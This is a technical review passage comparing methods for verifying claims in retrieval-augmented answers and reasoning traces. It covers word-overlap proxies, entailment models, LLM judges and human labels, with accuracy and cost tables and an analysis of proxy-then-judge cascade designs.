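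*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) measured the cost of two checkers on 495 human-labelled claims. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, prompted to reply with a single label, cost $8.93 per 1,000 claims. Jev, a commercial model that returns a label and a probability without writing any text, cost about $0.05. Both authors work for a company that sells claim verification, though they report no special terms from either supplier. Requests to GPT-6 Astra averaged 843 input tokens and 10 output tokens, so a longer source would raise the price roughly in proportion.

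Word overlap costs almost nothing by comparison. The three human annotators in the fact-checking study by Niwa and colleagues cost $7.50 per claim, about 840 times as much as the GPT-6 Astra judge, although they also had to read web pages.

### The Helsinki experiment

Valjakka and colleagues tested how much a checker's results depend on the definition it applies. They had three small models each answer the same 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, for a total of 900 answers. One annotator labelled every answer for factual correctness under the truth rule, which accepts true additions to the dataset's short reference answer. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.808.

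The researchers then compared automatic labels with the first annotator's. ROUGE-L and BERTScore measured similarity to the reference answer. The researchers chose thresholds for these scores on two-thirds of the answers and applied them to the rest. The entailment model flagged an answer if the probability that the reference implied it was below 0.5. Seven LLM judges used different prompts. Under the support prompt, they were to flag any claim that the reference didn't support, without using outside knowledge. Under the correctness prompt, they were to flag only contradictions and specific false details.

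The table gives the range of kappa over the three answering models. The percentages combine all 900 answers.

| Method | Kappa with the annotator | Correct answers flagged | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.35 to 0.47 | 13% | 49% |
| BERTScore | 0.32 to 0.49 | 29% | 31% |
| Entailment model | 0.03 to 0.05 | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4, support prompt | 0.02 to 0.31 | 76% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4, correctness prompt | 0.62 to 0.78 | 15% | 12% |
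| Claude Opus 4.7, support prompt | 0.69 to 0.74 | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness prompt | 0.71 to 0.76 | 11% | 14% |

Changing the prompt greatly changed GPT-5.4's results but barely affected Claude Opus 4.7's. The correctness prompt was also longer and more structured than the support prompt, so Valjakka and colleagues tested a short and a structured version of each definition on GPT-5-mini. Kappa was 0.41 (short) and 0.31 (structured) for the support prompts, and 0.71 (short) and 0.74 (structured) for the correctness prompts, so the definition mattered much more than the format.

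To see why the support prompt flagged so many correct answers, the researchers removed extra material from answers that both annotators had passed. For example, when asked which city the River Yarra flows through, a model had correctly said Melbourne and added that it is the capital of Victoria. Another language model deleted such additions without rewording anything, and people checked that the core answer remained. On the 138 usable answers, GPT-5-mini's false-alarm rate under the support prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so true elaborations caused more than half of its false alarms.

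These results don't show how the methods would rank at checking support in reasoning traces. The methods compared short answers with reference answers instead of source documents, and the annotator labelled whether the answers were true. By the support rule, GPT-5-mini was right to flag the answer that mentioned Victoria, because the reference answer was just "Melbourne". Claude Opus 4.7 may have agreed with the annotator more than GPT-5.4 did because it followed the support prompt less literally. GPT-5.4 could even be the better support checker, but nobody labelled these answers for support.

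The entailment model's near-zero kappa is even less informative. A bare reference such as "Melbourne" doesn't entail a full sentence about a river, so even the correct core of an answer could fail the entailment test. Lowering the model's threshold to 0.01, the best value in hindsight, raised kappa to between 0.22 and 0.40. A source document would be a much better premise.

Two other findings are more likely to carry over to traces. Llama 3 8B passed all six simple cases that tested whether judges could follow the correctness prompt, yet its kappa on the real answers was only 0.22 to 0.47. A few easy examples are therefore a poor test of a judge. The three best judges also disagreed with the annotator more often on longer answers, with rates of 4–5% for answers of up to 32 tokens and 18–19% for complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Longer answers contain more claims that could fail, which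 is another reason to check claims separately.

### What claim-verification benchmarks test

A checker may also score well on a benchmark because the claims are easy. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets that developers often use to compare checkers. They had GPT-4o-mini write its reasoning and a verdict for 30,400 examples from nine datasets, and kept the 24,100 cases where the verdict matched the existing label. They then reviewed 1,000 examples by hand and found six kinds of reasoning.

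By far the most common requirement was finding a passage that directly states or contradicts the claim. Combining information from several sentences was much less common, although about half of the examples from one set of news summaries required it. No more than about 0.9% of the examples in any dataset required checking a claim step by step.

The filter dropped every example that GPT-4o-mini got wrong, so it probably removed many hard cases, and the true share of difficult reasoning may be higher. Even so, a high score on this collection is mostly evidence about claims like step 1, which report something from the source, and provides little evidence about step 2.

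To study errors, Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small verifier with one billion parameters on the collected reasoning. On LLM-AggreFact, its most common mistake was to accept a claim because the wording resembled the source. It did this on 5.3% of all examples and failed to combine evidence on another 4.6%. A checker trained to reason can therefore still be misled by matching words, though these percentages don't show what fraction of its errors came from lexical overlap.

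On scientific claims, 41.4% of the verifier's errors came from excessive caution, such as rejecting a claim because one detail wasn't explicit, and 32.8% involved negation or time. On mathematical claims, 43.2% were arithmetic errors. A larger model might do better, but these errors suggest that a small verifier, like the proxy it replaces, may flag correct derived claims as unsupported.

One of their examples also shows why a judge's explanation should be read with care. The source gives the boiling point of water as 212°F, and the claim gives it as 100°C. A specialised verifier with seven billion parameters rejected the claim. The small verifier correctly accepted it, but its reasoning first equated 100°C with 100°F and then gave the right conversion.

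### Newer results on reasoning steps

The GRACE data allow a more direct test, because people labelled whether the supplied documents supported each step. Pham and colleagues gave each judge the documents, the question, the whole trace and a list of error types, and compared its verdicts with human labels on 2,044 steps. Kappa between the annotators was 0.82. The table gives F1 from 0 to 100, with each column averaged over two datasets. The last row is calculated from the share of bad steps in each dataset, on the assumption that F1 measures how well a judge finds bad steps.

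| Judge | Facts from several passages | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 75.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on GRACE | 77.3 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.2 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 | 37.3 |
| Flagging every step | 63.4 | 46.3 |

The larger judges did about as well on deductions as on facts, which neither a proxy nor the older entailment model could do. The two small models did worse than flagging everything, so using an LLM judge doesn't guarantee quality. Training on 6,915 traces labelled by other models closed much of the gap for Qwen3 8B. The test is weighted towards difficult steps, and Pham and colleagues didn't include lexical or embedding proxies, so it doesn't measure a judge's advantage over them.

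Removing the list of error types from the prompt lowered Gemma's average F1 from 77.5 to 68.8. Judging one step at a time, with the earlier steps in view, lowered Gemma's score to 67.3 but slightly raised that of Qwen3.5 27B, from 74.6 to 75.6. Judging the whole trace in one request also uses fewer input tokens because the source is sent only once, so both methods are worth testing on labelled traces.

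Judges do well when the evidence is short and easy to find. In *Verifiable by Construction*, an LLM judge decided whether a quotation supported a clinical claim, and its kappas with the two annotators were 0.86 and 0.81, close to the 0.85 between the annotators. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 unsupported claims that one annotator found, and GPT-5.2 missed one. But GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that another annotator accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter standard for overstatement. The sample was also balanced using Gemini's own verdicts and included only about 50 claims that Gemini had passed. Even if several percent of the claims Gemini passes are unsupported, a sample that small could contain none of them.

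LLM judges have more trouble detecting errors that spread through a trace. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) compares a judge with a human annotator on 2,203 claims about three cities. Kappa was 0.74 for separating acceptable claims from errors, but in 51 cases the judge accepted a conclusion that followed from an earlier false claim. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), GPT-4o detected 72.0% of 346 planted hallucinations in the text of the first agent in a chain, but 50.9% after three more agents worked on it. Checking early steps first, and keeping rejected ones out of the source used to check later steps, should reduce both problems.

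Earlier judges beat proxies less consistently. GPT-4o-mini clearly beat the combined similarity score in Sinha's tests, but Adlakha and colleagues' results don't show that GPT-4 did better than word overlap.

### A proxy first, then a judge

A two-stage design saves money by sending only part of the claims to a judge:

1. The proxy scores every claim.
2. Claims below the threshold for suspicion pass without further checks.
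3. The judge compares each flagged claim with the source and either confirms or removes the flag.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 claims are unsupported. The proxy uses threshold A from the earlier examples, with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85. The judge's recall of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95 are invented for this example. The results below use GPT-6 Astra's price per claim and assume that the proxy and judge make independent errors.

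| Design | Claims judged | Unsupported claims caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Judge's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | 0 | 800 | 200 | 1,350 | 0.37 | $0 |
| Judge alone | 10,000 | 900 | 100 | 450 | 0.67 | $89 |
| Proxy, then judge | 2,150 | 720 | 280 | 68 | 0.91 | $19 |
| Proxy, then perfect judge | 2,150 | 800 | 200 | 0 | 1.00 | $19 |

Running the judge only on claims the proxy flags removes most of the proxy's false alarms and cuts the judge's cost by nearly four-fifths. But the proxy fails to flag 200 unsupported claims, and even a perfect judge couldn't catch them because it never receives them. The judge misses another 80, so the two stages together miss 280, nearly three times as many as the judge alone.

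In general, with recalls *r*₁ and *r*₂ and specificities *s*₁ and *s*₂, independent errors give

recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂ and false-alarm rate = (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂).

Recall can't exceed *r*₁ whether or not the errors are independent. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) notes the same ceiling for security scanners followed by a language model. *Agentic Security* (2026) derives the two products and warns that the second stage adds nothing if it repeats the first stage's errors. Here the stages are more likely to share only some errors, since both can misjudge derived claims. If the judge's specificity were only 0.80 on the supported claims that the proxy flags, false alarms would rise from 68 to 270 and precision would fall to 0.73.

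The 200 lost claims are also the ones most like the source, such as the one with the wrong month in step 3. So the final list of errors would contain many inventions and few contradictions, even if the model made both equally often.

*MAM-AI* (2026) describes this design in use on a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. A specialised detector, Lynx 70B, checked 2,989 answers, and GPT-5 reread every answer Lynx flagged. Only 36–57% of Lynx's flags were right, depending on the version of the system, so the second stage was badly needed. But the reported hallucination rate can't include any hallucinations Lynx missed.

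The first stage should therefore have high recall, even if it raises many false alarms. In *HalluDetect* (2025), which covers legal chatbots, two trained detectors had recalls of 0.97 and 0.98 against human labels, but precisions of only 0.31 and 0.28. They would make better first stages than threshold A if they performed similarly on traces. Lowering a proxy's threshold also raises recall, but with word overlap, catching step 3 would require forwarding every claim.

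### Forwarding uncertain claims

Another design sends the judge the claims that the first stage is unsure about, so the judge can overturn some passes as well as some flags. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a system that accepts an entailment model's verdict when its confidence is above 0.99 and sends the remaining claims to a language model. On 659 general claims, the entailment model decided about 40%, and the combined system was 94.0% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the language model alone. On scientific claims, however, about 10% of the entailment model's confident verdicts were wrong, and the language model did not check them.

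Do Rosario and Atef tested the same idea with Jev and GPT-6 Astra. All the designs had almost the same balanced accuracy, averaged over 11 datasets, but they differed in the share of unsupported claims they accepted.

| Design | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Jev, with uncertain claims sent to GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
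| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |

The combined design forwarded about 30% of claims on average. Forwarding a similar share of claims at random gave a balanced accuracy of 73.4% at a cost of $2.81, and 495 claims were too few to show that choosing by confidence was better. Jev's probability separated supported from unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.87. Its confidence separated its own right and wrong verdicts with an AUROC of only 0.72, which matters more for deciding what to forward.

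On the sample's 45 reasoning steps from REVEAL, GPT-6 Astra had a balanced accuracy of 80.5% and Jev had 72.9%. Only 11 of those steps were supported, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Sending the judge only the claims that a word-overlap proxy is uncertain about won't catch errors like step 3, which looks like the proxy's most certain pass. Sending a random sample of passed claims is a better safeguard. In the worked example, 7,850 claims pass and 200 of them are unsupported, so a sample of 400 would contain about ten unsupported claims. The judge would flag about nine of these and about 20 supported claims, so people should check its flags before using them to estimate the miss rate. Claims with numbers, dates or negations could also go straight to the judge, whatever their overlap score.

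### When a proxy alone is enough

For a small collection, a proxy saves little money. At $7.50 per claim, 200 human labels cost $1,500, which would pay for GPT-6 Astra to judge about 168,000 claims with sources of the length that Do Rosario and Atef used. Anyone with a few thousand claims and short sources can send all of them to a judge and spend most of the budget on labels to validate the judge. With millions of claims or very long sources, using a proxy as a first stage saves substantially more.

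A proxy is enough on its own when support means exact copying. If every quotation, file path or record number has to appear in the source, a program can test that directly, and a judge would only add errors. The test covers only the copied item, not the statement around it, as shown by the coding agents that named the wrong file.

A proxy is also enough when people make the final judgement. It can select which traces they should read first, as long as nobody assumes the unread ones are free of unsupported claims. It can also help estimate an overall error rate when PPI++ corrects the estimate using a random sample of human-annotated traces.

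For any other use, the proxy first needs to meet a stated target for recall and precision against blind labels from the same kind of trace. It will rarely do so on traces with many calculations or inferences. If a missed contradiction could cause harm, as in a patient's record, every claim should go to a judge, and people should label a random sample of the claims it passes.
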